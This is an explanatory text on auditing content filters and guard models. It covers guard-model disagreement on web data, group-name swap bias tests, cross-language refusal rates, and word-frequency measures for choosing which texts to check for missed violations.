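Labelled datasets may not resemble the text that a filter handles in use. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) therefore tested filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. They ran four filters of the kind used to clean training data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual vocabulary, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. They then ran three guard models on the same text.

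None of the four filters flagged any of 257,210 sentences in the sample. Each guard model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of these, or 1.5–4.2%. Stranisci and colleagues describe these flagged sentences as harm that the filters missed, but the filters were not built to catch many of them. More than two thirds of Llama Guard 3's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, and almost a quarter of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics.

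MD-Judge, a guard model trained on a detailed list of harms, identified the best candidates for real misses. It placed 2,948 of the sentences under "representation and toxicity", a category that overlaps with what three of the four filters are designed to detect. These sentences are real misses only if MD-Judge classified them correctly, which is uncertain because the guard models often disagreed with one another.

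| Pair | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| **MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard** | 0.60 |
| **List of sexual vocabulary and Qwen3Guard** | 0.50 |
| **List of sexual vocabulary and MD-Judge** | 0.50 |
| **Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge** | 0.34 |
| **Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard** | 0.30 |
| **List of sexual vocabulary and Llama Guard 3** | 0.25 |

Qwen3Guard agreed more with a simple word list than with Llama Guard 3. Some of that agreement may be correct, since a sentence full of sexual terms often has sexual content. But a guard model and a word list can also both wrongly flag a sentence from a medical page. Agreement between two filters is therefore weak evidence that a flag is right if both may be responding to the same words.

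Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a training set. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models had flagged. One sentence described how people scrape a wart to examine it. A classifier flagged it and Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial, but a student wanted to keep it because removing it would lose useful health information.

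The 91.3% is not the guard models' false-alarm rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences for the disagreement between systems, and such sentences are harder than average. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, while the guard models classified it as safe or unsafe under their own policies, so a student could reasonably keep a sentence that broke such a policy. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46.

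The result shows why a second filter's flag should count only as a lead until people have checked it against the audited filter's policy. Leads can still be useful when most of them turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example, the filter passed 992,000 texts, of which 0.2% broke the policy. If people confirmed only 8.7% of a second filter's flags on such texts, labelling the flagged texts would still find misses more than 40 times as fast as labelling a random sample of the passed texts.

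### Comparing groups

An auditor may also want to know whether a filter protects some groups of people less than others. Comparing overall miss rates can give the wrong answer if the texts about each group come from different sources. Shukla and colleagues turned on AutoMod's filters one at a time and measured how much of the relevant hate each one stopped:

| AutoMod filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | Overall |
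|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disability** | 22% | 44% | 3% | 11% |
| **Misogyny** | 27% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| **Race, ethnicity and religion** | 17% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| **Sex, sexuality and gender** | 32% | 25% | 6% | 18% |

The disability filter looks weakest overall because at least 60% of its test messages must have come from ToxiGen, on which every filter did badly. This is why its overall figure, 11%, is so close to its ToxiGen figure. For misogyny, ToxiGen's share was only about a third. If each dataset counted equally, the disability filter would average 23%, the highest of the four. An auditor should therefore compare groups within each dataset, or give every group the same mix of texts.

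The web-page audit by Stranisci and colleagues has a similar problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions. At least one training-data filter had already flagged each of these sentences, so neither figure applies to ordinary web text. The list of sexual vocabulary also flagged 99% of the Central American sentences, so many of them probably came from sexual pages, and Llama Guard 3 may have reacted to that content rather than to the region.

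Swapping group names avoids this difficulty because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues built 25,738 pairs from short templates and 9,190 from real posts. For instance, "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the five services, while "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on every service, especially "gay", which raised them by 0.24 on average. Amazon's scores changed most for Muslim and Jewish terms, while OpenAI's changed least overall. Terms for Latin American people often lowered the score compared with terms for white people. The effects were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because a sentence that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise.

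Training data is a likely explanation, as it was for Perspective's early fault with identity terms. Of the HateXplain sentences containing the neutral group names that Hartmann and colleagues swapped, 85% were hateful. A filter trained on similar data could learn to associate the names with hate, and would then also give lower scores to hate that doesn't name its target. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that training sets contain too few examples of hate against Asian and Latin American people, which would fit both the lower scores for these groups' names and the tendency to miss hate against them.

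The swaps have to keep the meaning comparable. Hartmann and colleagues used "straight" as the counterpart of "trans", although one word describes sexual orientation and the other gender, so a change in the score has more than one possible cause. In real posts, a stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another. Short templates avoid most of these problems, but they are less like what people write. An auditor should also count how many verdicts change, because a score shift of 0.06 changes the verdict only for texts near the threshold.

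Even with a well-made swap, an auditor can't tell whether a difference comes from the filter or from its policy. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) filled 421 HateCheck templates with the names of seven groups and compared each group's errors with those of the other six. When the models were given a definition of hate speech that left out immigrants, one model stopped covering hate against immigrants. An auditor should record that as a gap in the policy rather than a blind spot in the filter.

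### Comparing languages

Separating policy from detection is even harder across languages, because companies may have different rules for different countries. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues used 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages to collect more than 700,000 replies from 15 language models. For models that run on a company's servers, they sent the requests from up to 12 countries.

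They counted outright refusals separately from "soft moderation", such as evasive, incomplete or heavily qualified answers. Zulu prompts had the highest combined rate, 34%, compared with 28% for German and 22% for Portuguese. But the models refused German prompts more often than Zulu ones (13% versus about 9%), while soft moderation was more common for Zulu prompts (25% versus 14%).

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models may be more cautious in Zulu because they have seen little Zulu text, and that German refusals may reflect stricter regulation. These are guesses, and measurement error could explain some of the gap. The team's own classifier labelled 54% of all replies as soft moderation, while Gemini and ChatGPT each labelled about 16%. One disputed reply only disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people. If the automatic judges are less accurate in Zulu than in German, their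 errors would also appear as a difference between the languages.

Some differences between models look more like policy. DeepSeek's online service refused or gave soft answers to 41% of the prompts about religion in China, compared with 2% for GPT-4o-mini. Both models can presumably recognise that the prompts are about religion, so the large gap more likely reflects different rules or training choices. When the researchers ran DeepSeek on their own computers, the rate was about 24%, which suggests that the online service adds restrictions. Across all topics the difference was much smaller. Soft answers made up 27% of replies online and 23% locally, although the paper's abstract reports the opposite direction.

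None of these figures is a miss rate, because the replies reflect both the models' own behaviour and any filters around them, and a model that refuses many questions in Zulu may still answer the harmful ones. To look for a detection failure, an auditor needs violating examples and contrasting harmless ones in both languages, and native speakers to confirm that each translation has the same status under the policy as the original.

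Suppose a filter flags 80% of threats and 5% of harmless contrasts in English. If it flags 90% and 12% in Zulu, it may just be stricter there, and a higher threshold for Zulu might bring both figures close to the English ones. If it instead flags 65% and 12% in Zulu, no threshold will do that. Raising the threshold would let through more threats, and lowering it would flag more harmless contrasts, so the filter is worse at telling the two apart in Zulu.

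## Using word frequency to choose what to test

Auditors can also use word counts to decide where to look for misses. A computer can count the words in millions of texts before anyone labels one. There are two arguments for testing rare words. First, the filter's training data contains few examples of a rare word, so the filter is more likely to misclassify texts that contain it. Second, rare words often carry the topic of a sentence, while common ones such as "the" and "of" mostly serve a grammatical role.

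A word can be unfamiliar to a filter without being important to the meaning of a text, and vice versa. "Whilst" is fairly rare but means the same as "while", so handling it badly does little harm. "Not" appears in every training set and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. To find misses, an auditor mainly needs to know which words are unfamiliar to the filter. Importance to meaning also matters, because an unfamiliar word does the most damage when the filter's verdict depends on it.

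### Four measures

Suppose a filter receives 1 million messages in a month, containing 50 million words. "Numpty", a mild British insult, occurs 2,000 times across 1,600 messages. It occurs only 10 times in the 20 million words of labelled text that the developers trained the filter on.

| Measure | Formula | Value for "numpty" |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative frequency** | occurrences / total words × 1,000,000 | 40 per million in traffic, 0.5 in training data |
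| **Surprisal** | −log₂(occurrences / total words) | −log₂(0.00004) = 14.6 bits in traffic |
| **Inverse document frequency (IDF)** | log₂(all texts / texts with the word) | log₂(1,000,000 / 1,600) = 9.3 |
| **Traffic-to-training ratio** | frequency in traffic / frequency in training data | 40 / 0.5 = 80 |

Surprisal comes from information theory and rises by one bit each time a word's probability halves. "The" makes up about 5% of the words in English text, so its surprisal is about 4.3 bits. A language model can also calculate surprisal from context, so "lights" is less surprising after "traffic" than after "boiled".

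Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed the measure now called IDF for searching document collections. It gives more weight to a match on a rare word than to a match on a common one. Her original version rounded the logarithms, so in a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 got a weight of 2 and a term found in 3 got a weight of 7. She described this kind of specificity as a statistical property, because even a word with a precise meaning doesn't help tell documents apart if most of them contain it.

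IDF depends on how many texts contain a word, while surprisal depends on how many times the word occurs. If one user had written all 2,000 "numpties" in 20 long messages, the surprisal would still be 14.6 bits, but the IDF would rise from 9.3 to 15.6. The formulas look alike, but Robertson's *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* warns against treating IDF as an amount of information, partly because the two probabilities refer to different events.

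### Why the ratio fits the claim about the filter

Raw rarity is a poor match for the claim about the filter because it ignores both what is in the training data and what people actually send. Here is "numpty" beside three other words:

| Word | Per million in traffic | Per million in training data | Ratio | Uses in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"poltroon"** (an old word for a coward) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
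| **"numpty"** | 40 | 0.5 | 80 | 10 |
| **"refund"** | 4,000 | 50 | 80 | 1,000 |
| **"idiot"** | 150 | 200 | 0.75 | 4,000 |

Testing "numpty" first would be more useful than starting with "poltroon", the rarest of these words. The filter may well handle "poltroon" badly, but the word appeared only five times in the month. "Numpty" has nearly as few training examples and 400 times as many live uses, so any weakness in handling it would let through far more text.

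The ratio alone can also mislead. "Refund" has the same ratio as "numpty", but its 1,000 training examples are probably enough to learn from. It is safer to require both a high ratio and few training uses, such as a ratio of at least 20 and fewer than 50 uses.

For a guard model, "training data" can mean either the general text that the underlying language model learned from or the labelled examples that turned it into a filter. If a word is common in the general text but absent from the labelled examples, the model probably represents its meaning well but was not trained on any examples of how the policy applies to it. An auditor with access to both datasets should calculate a ratio for each.

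Most auditors have access to neither. The simplest substitute is a public frequency list. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a set of test sentences with controlled word frequencies, gives some support for this. It took its frequencies from an outside list and found that every base model tested gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, with rank correlations of 0.98–0.99. Those are averages over groups of sentences, so the list is a better guide to a group of words than to any single word.

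Another substitute is surprisal from an open language model. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tried to predict when a model's answers to trivia questions were wrong. Adding phrase counts from the model's training corpus to its output probabilities improved the accuracy of these predictions by at most two percentage points. Training counts may therefore add little for an auditor who already has the probabilities, although detecting wrong answers is a different task from filtering.

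An auditor can also find words that have spread since the filter's release by comparing current traffic with traffic from before it. To build a list of specialist terms, Choi and colleagues started from Wikipedia's finance, medicine and law pages and kept 2,646 terms after automatic filtering and human review. A list like this doesn't show which terms people use, so the auditor still has to count them in the traffic.

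### Decisions that change the counts

The two collections should differ as little as possible except in what is being studied. If the traffic is chat and the training data is news comments, "lol" and "brb" may have the highest ratios. Kilgarriff warns in *Simple maths for keywords* that such irrelevant differences can dominate a comparison. Public frequency lists have the same problem, since word frequencies differ even between large general collections. In an example from the corpus software Sketch Engine, "shard" occurs 0.31 times per million words in the British National Corpus and 0.17 times per million in ukWaC, a collection of British web pages.

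A single user can also raise a word's rank by repeating it often. *Measuring Keyness* (Evert) recommends counting the texts that contain a word, where possible, because two earlier studies found this more robust than counting every occurrence.

Counting whole words usually works better than counting tokens. A filter might split "numpty" into "num" and "pty", which also occur in other words, so token counts would make the word look more common than it is. Those pieces may help the filter, though. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models did better than chance even on words that occurred only once in their training data, possibly because the pieces carried some of the meaning.

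Phrases are worth counting as well. "Touch grass", a dismissive way to tell someone to spend less time online, consists of two ordinary words, so only a count of the whole phrase would show that it was new. *Phrase-level Active Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a method that looks for phrases absent from the labelled text and picks those most frequent in the unlabelled text.

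A word that never occurs in the training data makes the ratio infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a constant N to both frequencies before dividing. Kilgarriff shows that the choice of N decides which words come out on top:

| Word | Traffic, per million | Training, per million | N = 0.01 | N = 1 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A new slang word** | 5 | 0 | **501** | 6.0 | 1.05 |
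| **"numpty"** | 40 | 0.5 | 78 | **27** | 1.39 |
| **A common word** | 400 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **1.67** |

A value around 1 suits this purpose because a much smaller one fills the list with words that hardly anyone uses, and a much larger one fills it with words the filter already has plenty of examples of.

Evert prefers to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio and use the end nearer to 1, with a correction for the number of words compared. If the auditor compares 50,000 words, this lower estimate is about 22 for "numpty" and about 7 for the new slang word. The method needs no smoothing constant, and a word can't reach the top of the ranking because of only a handful of occurrences.

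To compare miss rates across frequencies, the auditor should group words on a logarithmic scale, because equal steps in raw frequency would put nearly the whole vocabulary in the lowest group. On the Zipf scale, a word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and a word ten times as frequent scores one point higher. "Numpty" scores 4.6 in the traffic.

Words with a frequency of zero need their own group. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) looked up 429 rare English words in a public list and found that six had a frequency of zero. All six were real words, but the list also gives zero for misspellings and invented words, so someone has to read through the group.

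### Evidence that filters handle unfamiliar words worse

The most direct evidence comes from new words. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One sentence used an established word and the other a recent coinage with the same meaning. Six of the models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. OpenAI's moderation service did so in none, but only because it gave every sentence the same label.

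A flip can be a miss or a false alarm, as in the paraphrase tests by Pinneri and Louizos. Familiar rewordings also flipped verdicts in those tests, and this experiment did not include ordinary synonyms for comparison, so some of the 10% may be unrelated to novelty.

Filters also seem to get worse as language changes. *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical dictionary of hateful terms, cites earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10–15% in F1 on text written long before or after their training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues report a similar decline on Reddit, where GPT-4o's F1 for hateful content fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on those from 2022.

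That decline probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o missed more hate. One of the smaller models, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post, yet its F1 for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it called everything harmless, the hateful share of the posts must have fallen from about 50% to 29%, which by itself lowers precision and therefore F1. GPT-4o's detection rate for hateful posts, calculated from the published figures, was about 81% in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 31% to 36%. Anyone who uses F1 to show that a filter has become less effective over time should first check whether violations have become less common.

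*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. It concludes that such models can miss more harmful items outside their documented training coverage. This is weak evidence about rare words, because a dataset can be unfamiliar in its topics or definition of harm as well as its vocabulary.

Studies of language models in general give mixed evidence on whether rare words are harder for them. In *LongTail-Swap*, accuracy fell sharply from the most common words to the rarest. The gap between the best and worst models was also up to 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words, so rare words might help distinguish two filters that perform similarly on ordinary text. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) appears to show the opposite pattern. A simple classifier that tried to identify words from their representations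 was wrong 42% of the time for words with over 10 million training occurrences, but only 3% of the time for words with 100 to 1,000.

One likely reason is that common words have more senses. The same classifier was wrong on 34% of words with more than ten senses and 4% of words with one. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee a clear representation. This doesn't mean that models understand rare words better, since a representation can be easy to tell apart from others without capturing what the word means.

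A common word can also have a rare sense, but word counts combine all of a word's senses. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a British political insult. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) tested how well representations preserve such senses by training classifiers to recover a word's possible meanings, such as a food and an organisation for "apple", from its representation. Recognition dropped sharply when a sense made up less than about 30% of a word's uses.

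When they instead gave all of a word's senses equal weight in its representation, the rare senses were much easier to recover. The rarity of a sense was therefore a much bigger problem than its sharing a representation with other senses. Their models gave each word a single fixed representation, whereas modern filters adjust it to the context, so the 30% figure may not carry over. Losing rare senses also did little harm on five standard language tasks, which suggests that the problem could easily go undetected on an ordinary benchmark. An auditor can look for it by counting phrases or neighbouring words, such as "gammon" near "voters" instead of "eggs".

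### Evidence that rare words carry more meaning

Researchers often assume this claim without testing it. For example, *Improving Word Representations* (Jiao, King and Lyu, 2019) defines a word's semantic information as the logarithm of its frequency rank. By that definition, the 1,000th most common word has three times as much semantic information as the 10th. The assumption helped produce somewhat better word representations, but that doesn't show that the 1,000th word matters three times as much in a sentence.

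In *Vision-centric Token Compression in Large Language Model*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of hiding rare and frequent tokens. Their system turns long texts into images, which a small vision model compresses so that a language model has less to process. They hid a growing share of each text's tokens, averaged the representations of the rest, and measured the distance between that average and the features the vision model extracted from an image of the text. With up to 40% of the tokens hidden, hiding the rarest ones increased the distance sharply, while hiding the most frequent ones made little difference and sometimes reduced it. The pattern held for books, mathematical text and computer code.

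Part of this result may come from the training, which hid half the tokens, mostly frequent ones, and adjusted the vision model to match what was left. A system trained to match text without its common words will show little change when those words are removed. Repeating the test on a system trained without this step would show how much of the effect remains.

Another of their experiments suggests that hiding some tokens mattered more than choosing them by frequency. The system answered 17.1% of a set of trivia questions correctly when trained without hidden tokens, 24.9% when they hid tokens at random, and 25.2% when they mostly hid frequent ones. Averaging also discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would look identical. The study is reasonable evidence that rare tokens contribute more than frequent ones to a rough summary of a text's topic. However, it did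 not test a filter, and whether a text breaks a policy often depends on more than its topic.

Spärck Jones's experiments show the risk of ignoring common words. When she removed the most frequent terms from search requests, the highest recall the system could reach fell by at least 30%, and in one collection from 75% to 25%. About half the terms in the requests were very frequent. People can easily write insults using only common words, and an audit limited to rare words would miss them.

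### A fair test

No published study appears to have tested whether word frequency helps find what a content filter misses. The closest experiments come from machine translation, where researchers used frequency to choose which sentences people should translate as training data.

Haffari, Roy and Sarkar (2009), in *Active Learning for Statistical Phrase-based Machine Translation*, used almost the same ratio as above. They added 0.5 to every count, divided each phrase's probability in untranslated text by its probability in translated text, and averaged the results over each sentence. They started with 5,000 translated sentences and added 200 at a time. Sentences chosen by this ratio produced better translations from French, German and Spanish than the same number of randomly chosen ones.

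In *Bucking the Trend*, Bloodgood and Callison-Burch (2014) compared two ways of choosing unfamiliar text to translate. One selected phrases that were frequent in the untranslated pool but absent from the translated data. The other selected the sentences with the most unseen words, and it did worse. This fits the argument for using the ratio rather than raw rarity. However, they suspected that too many unknown words had disrupted the translation system's training, a problem that would not affect people looking for a filter's misses.

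Their finding about effort applies more directly. The frequency-based method looked clearly better than random selection when they counted sentences, but its advantage shrank when they counted words. The same could happen in an audit because long texts are more likely to contain an unusual word. If one word in 500 has a high ratio, about 4% of 20-word texts contain one, compared with 33% of 200-word texts. The guided sample would then take longer to label, and it might contain more violations just because its texts are longer.

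A test on a filter could use the 992,000 unflagged texts from the earlier example. Before anyone labels a text, the auditor writes down the rules for three samples of 2,000:

| Sample | Which unflagged texts are eligible |
|---|---|
| **Random** | All of them |
| **Rare-word** | Those with a word below 0.5 per million in a public list |
| **High-ratio** | Those with a word that has a ratio of at least 20 and fewer than 50 training uses |

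The auditor removes names and misspellings from both word lists and draws texts of similar length for all three samples. A limit of perhaps 20 texts per word keeps one fashionable term from filling a sample. The auditor also records each text's chance of selection so that the results can be reweighted. Labellers then receive all 6,000 texts in random order, without knowing which sample each came from. Averaging the ratio over a whole text, as Haffari and colleagues did, would work badly here. In a 20-word message where "numpty" has a ratio of 80 and every other word has a ratio of 1, the average is only about 5.

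Suppose they find these misses:

| Sample | Misses | Yield | 95% interval for yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 4 | 1 | |
| **Rare-word** | 6 | 1.5 | 0.36–7.2 |
| **High-ratio** | 20 | 5 | 1.7–20 |

The high-ratio sample does better than both the random sample and the rare-word sample, beating the latter by a factor of 3.3 (interval 1.3 to 10). It is unclear whether choosing rare words is any better than random selection. Detecting a yield of 2 with 80% probability would take about 11,000 labels in each sample, so a small study that finds no benefit from rare words would be weak evidence that there is none.

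The yield could still be high because violations are more common in these texts, for instance if people use new slang mostly in arguments. To check, the auditor can replace each high-ratio word in the missed texts with a familiar synonym, such as "idiot" for "numpty". If the filter flags most of the new versions, the vocabulary was probably the problem. If it still passes them, something else in the text caused the misses, and adding more examples of "numpty" to the training data is unlikely to help.

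## Where word frequency fails as a measure of semantic weight

Replacing "numpty" with "idiot" tests whether unfamiliar vocabulary caused a miss. It doesn't measure the word's semantic weight, which is how much the meaning of a text changes when someone removes or replaces the word. An auditor might use rarity as a substitute for semantic weight because rare words have more of it on average, but this can fail in a particular sentence, where the rarest word may be a misspelling and the most important one may be "not".

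### Common words that carry the meaning

"Not" is one of the most common words in English, but removing it from "The medicine is not safe for children" reverses the meaning. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word out of the Seventh Commandment, so their Bible read "Thou shalt commit adultery". They received a heavy fine and an order to destroy all 1,000 copies, according to Times Higher Education.

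An audit that replaces the rarest word in each text and checks whether the filter's verdict changes would replace words like "medicine" but never "not". A filter that ignores negation, as Perspective seems to have done on HateCheck, could therefore score well.

Common words can also combine into an insult or a threat that no single word reveals. "Everyone was happier before you came" is hostile, and "We know where you park" can be hostile in some conversations. A search for rare words would miss both. A count of phrases would miss them too, because people make up remarks like these as they go, and the shorter phrases in them ("before you came") are ordinary.

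Like "gammon", "plum" is a common word with a rare sense. In Britain, "you plum" is a mild insult. Suppose 5,000 posts on a gardening forum contain the word and 50 of them use it as an insult. A random sample of 100 of those posts would contain about one insult, so an auditor checking the sample would hardly notice if the filter missed all 50.

A language model can help separate a word's senses. Marquart, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Text Analysis and Deep Learning*, hid a word in a sentence and had BERT estimate which words could fill the gap. For "leader" in one sentence from *Harvard Business Review*, BERT gave "physicist" a probability of 46% and "scientist" 26%, so the writer was probably describing someone who leads in ideas rather than a boss. An auditor could do the same with "plum" and set aside the posts where the model predicts "idiot" instead of "peach". The model predicts from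 the surrounding words, so this may work even if it hasn't learned the slang sense.

### Rare words that carry little

In "Order 48213 for Mrs Szczepańska arrived tooday", the rarest items are a number, a surname and a misspelling. Without them, a reader still learns that someone's order has arrived. Items like these can fill a list of rare words and use up labelling time. But a filter can't ignore them all, because the number matters in "Take 10 tablets", and a name may show whether a threat has a target.

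The 2013 *Durkheim Project Data Analysis Report* describes classifiers that used words in clinical notes to tell groups of patients apart. Tens of thousands of words occurred fewer than five times in the notes, and the classifiers used at most a few hundred of these rare words. Removing rare words still made the classifiers less accurate, so some of them were useful. But the report also warns that the classifiers relied on details that only a handful of patients shared.

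A word can also be rare in general English but common in one community. "Purl", the name of a knitting stitch, might appear in half the posts on a knitting forum. A general frequency list would give it a high weight, although it hardly helps distinguish posts on that forum. Sampling posts that contain such words would be little better than sampling the forum at random.

Counting words in the forum's own posts solves that problem but can create the opposite one. If members constantly use a particular insult, it becomes common and appears to matter less, although its meaning hasn't changed. *Relating Zipf's law to textual information* (2018) raises a similar objection to theories that derive a word's frequency from its meaning, which is that the same word normally has widely different frequencies in different texts without a matching change in meaning.

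### One sentence, two rankings

The table ranks the words in "Marjorie, the medicine is not safe for children" twice, first from rarest to most common in general English, and then by how much removing each one changes what a reader would conclude.

| Word | Rank by rarity | What a reader concludes without it | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Marjorie"** | 1 | The same warning | 6–8 (tied) |
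| **"medicine"** | 2 | Something is unsafe for children, but it is unclear what | 2–3 (tied) |
| **"safe"** | 3 | The medicine is not for children, for some unstated reason | 5 |
| **"children"** | 4 | The medicine is unsafe for someone | 2–3 (tied) |
| **"not"** | 5 | The medicine is safe for children | 1 |
| **"for"** | 6 | The same warning, in broken English | 6–8 (tied) |
| **"is"** | 7 | The same warning, in the style of a headline | 6–8 (tied) |
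| **"the"** | 8 | Medicine in general is unsafe for children | 4 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. An auditor who tested only the three rarest words would test the name and skip "not". Even "the" has some effect, because without it the warning seems to cover every medicine.

Other readers might order the middle of the table differently. Replacing words instead of removing them would also change the order. Removing "safe" leaves a similar warning, but replacing it with "dangerous" reverses the meaning. An auditor should decide in advance whether to remove or replace words. The auditor should then ask several people the same question about every version, such as "Can a child take this medicine?", and count how many answers change.

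### Words of middling frequency

An early alternative to weighting words by rarity treats both the most common and the rarest words as unimportant. *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (Luhn, 1958) describes how a computer could summarise technical papers and magazine articles. The computer scored each word by its frequency and distribution in the article, scored each sentence from its words, and printed the highest-scoring sentences.

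The textbook chapter *Automatic Text Analysis* explains that Luhn used two frequency cut-offs to exclude words that were too common or too rare. He assumed that a word's power to indicate content was greatest halfway between them. Rarity here is measured within the article, so a technical term that the writer repeats ten times can count as moderately frequent even if most people have never heard it.

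The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and according to the chapter, people have to find them by trial and error. *Unsupervised extraction of local and global keywords from a single text* (2023) puts the lower cut-off roughly where ten or more words share the same frequency.

Later evidence for the middle frequency range is mixed. *Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) examined two search models that learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. In one, mid-frequency words had the longest vectors and so the most influence, although the model was trained without labels showing which documents were relevant to which searches. In the other, vector length increased with frequency. *LScDC* (2019), which describes a dictionary of scientific words, cites earlier work in which common words helped to sort texts into categories.

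Luhn's method suits long articles better than chat messages. Every word in the warning to Marjorie occurs once, so counts within the message can't rank them. People usually apply the upper cut-off by deleting a fixed list of common words, and many such lists include "not". Deleting those words reduces both "The medicine is safe for children" and "The medicine is not safe for children" to "medicine safe children".

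### Words that cluster

Two equally common words can be spread differently across texts. Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, compared "boycott" and "somewhat", each of which occurred about 1,000 times in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. If scattered at random, each word would have appeared in about 1,000 stories. "Somewhat" appeared in 979, close to chance, but "boycott" appeared in only 676 because stories about boycotts tend to repeat the word.

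Montemurro and Zanette (2009), in *Towards the quantification of the semantic information encoded in written language*, built a measure from this kind of clustering within a single text. They divide the text into equal parts and calculate how evenly a word is spread across them:

H(w) = −Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) log₂(nⱼ / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the whole text and nⱼ the number of times it occurs in part j. They then compare H with its average over random shufflings of the text:

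information(w) = frequency of w × (average H after shuffling − H in the real text)

Suppose a word occurs eight times in a long text with four parts. If it occurs twice in each part, H is 2 bits. If all eight occurrences are in one part, H is 0. Shuffling the text's words gives an average H of about 1.68 bits, because random placement is usually a little uneven. The clustered word therefore scores about 1.68 times its frequency, while the evenly spread word scores slightly below zero.

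In Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, "for" occurs 1,123 times and is spread almost evenly, while "instinct" occurs only 69 times, nearly all of them in two sections. The ten highest-scoring words in the book include "species", "varieties", "hybrids" and "selection", even though the scoring method uses no dictionary. But "on" ranks first and "of" seventh. *Complexity and universality in the long-range order of words* (Montemurro and Zanette, 2015) attributes this to the high frequency of such words, which greatly magnifies chance unevenness in where they occur.

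The measure also needs a lot of text. It worked best with parts of about 3,000 words for Darwin and 700 for Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind*, while a chat message might have 20 words. An auditor could join a month of messages into one text, but the highest-scoring words would then be the topics of particular days, such as "refund" after a service failure, rather than the words that turn a complaint into a threat.

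### Words with unusual neighbours

A word's neighbours are another sign of how specific it is. "The" occurs next to almost anything, while "sandwich" tends to occur near words about food. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) ln[p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

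The sum runs over every possible neighbour w′. Here p(w′) is that word's share of the whole text, and p(w′|w) is its share of the words within a fixed distance of w. KL(w) is 0 if w has the same mix of neighbours as the text in general.

Suppose there are only two possible neighbours, "eat" and "drive", each with a 50% share overall. If 90% of the neighbours of "sandwich" are "eat", its score is

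0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

A rare word can get a high score by accident. If the auditor has seen "ciabatta" next to only one neighbour, its score is 0.69 whichever neighbour that was. Oyama and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the text to remove any real connection between words, then subtracting the average score that remains.

| Word | Next to "eat" | Next to "drive" | Raw score | Average after shuffling | Corrected score |
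|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"the"** | 5,500 | 4,500 | 0.005 | Below 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **"sandwich"** | 900 | 100 | 0.37 | Below 0.001 | 0.37 |
| **"ciabatta"** | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The corrected score of 0 for "ciabatta" means only that one neighbour is too little evidence.

In a real collection of 17 million words, "the" had a raw score of 0.04 and "for" 0.10. Rare words such as "dasyprocta", the scientific name for a group of rodents, scored highest, at around 10 or 11. Oyama and colleagues conclude that rarer words are more informative, but that much of the apparent link between rarity and informativeness, especially among the rarest words, comes from too little data.

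One test of the correction used pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat, where the task was to pick the more general word. Always choosing the more frequent word would score 100% on pairs where the general word is more frequent and 0% on the rest. The raw score was right on 96% of the first group and 18% of the second, so it mostly followed frequency. The corrected score was right on 66% and 63%, so it contains some information about meaning that frequency lacks, though it still gets about a third of the pairs wrong.

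The advantage over plain counts also varies with the task. Oyama and colleagues looked for keywords in 15 document collections by multiplying each word's count by its raw score. This did better than the count alone in ten collections and worse in five.

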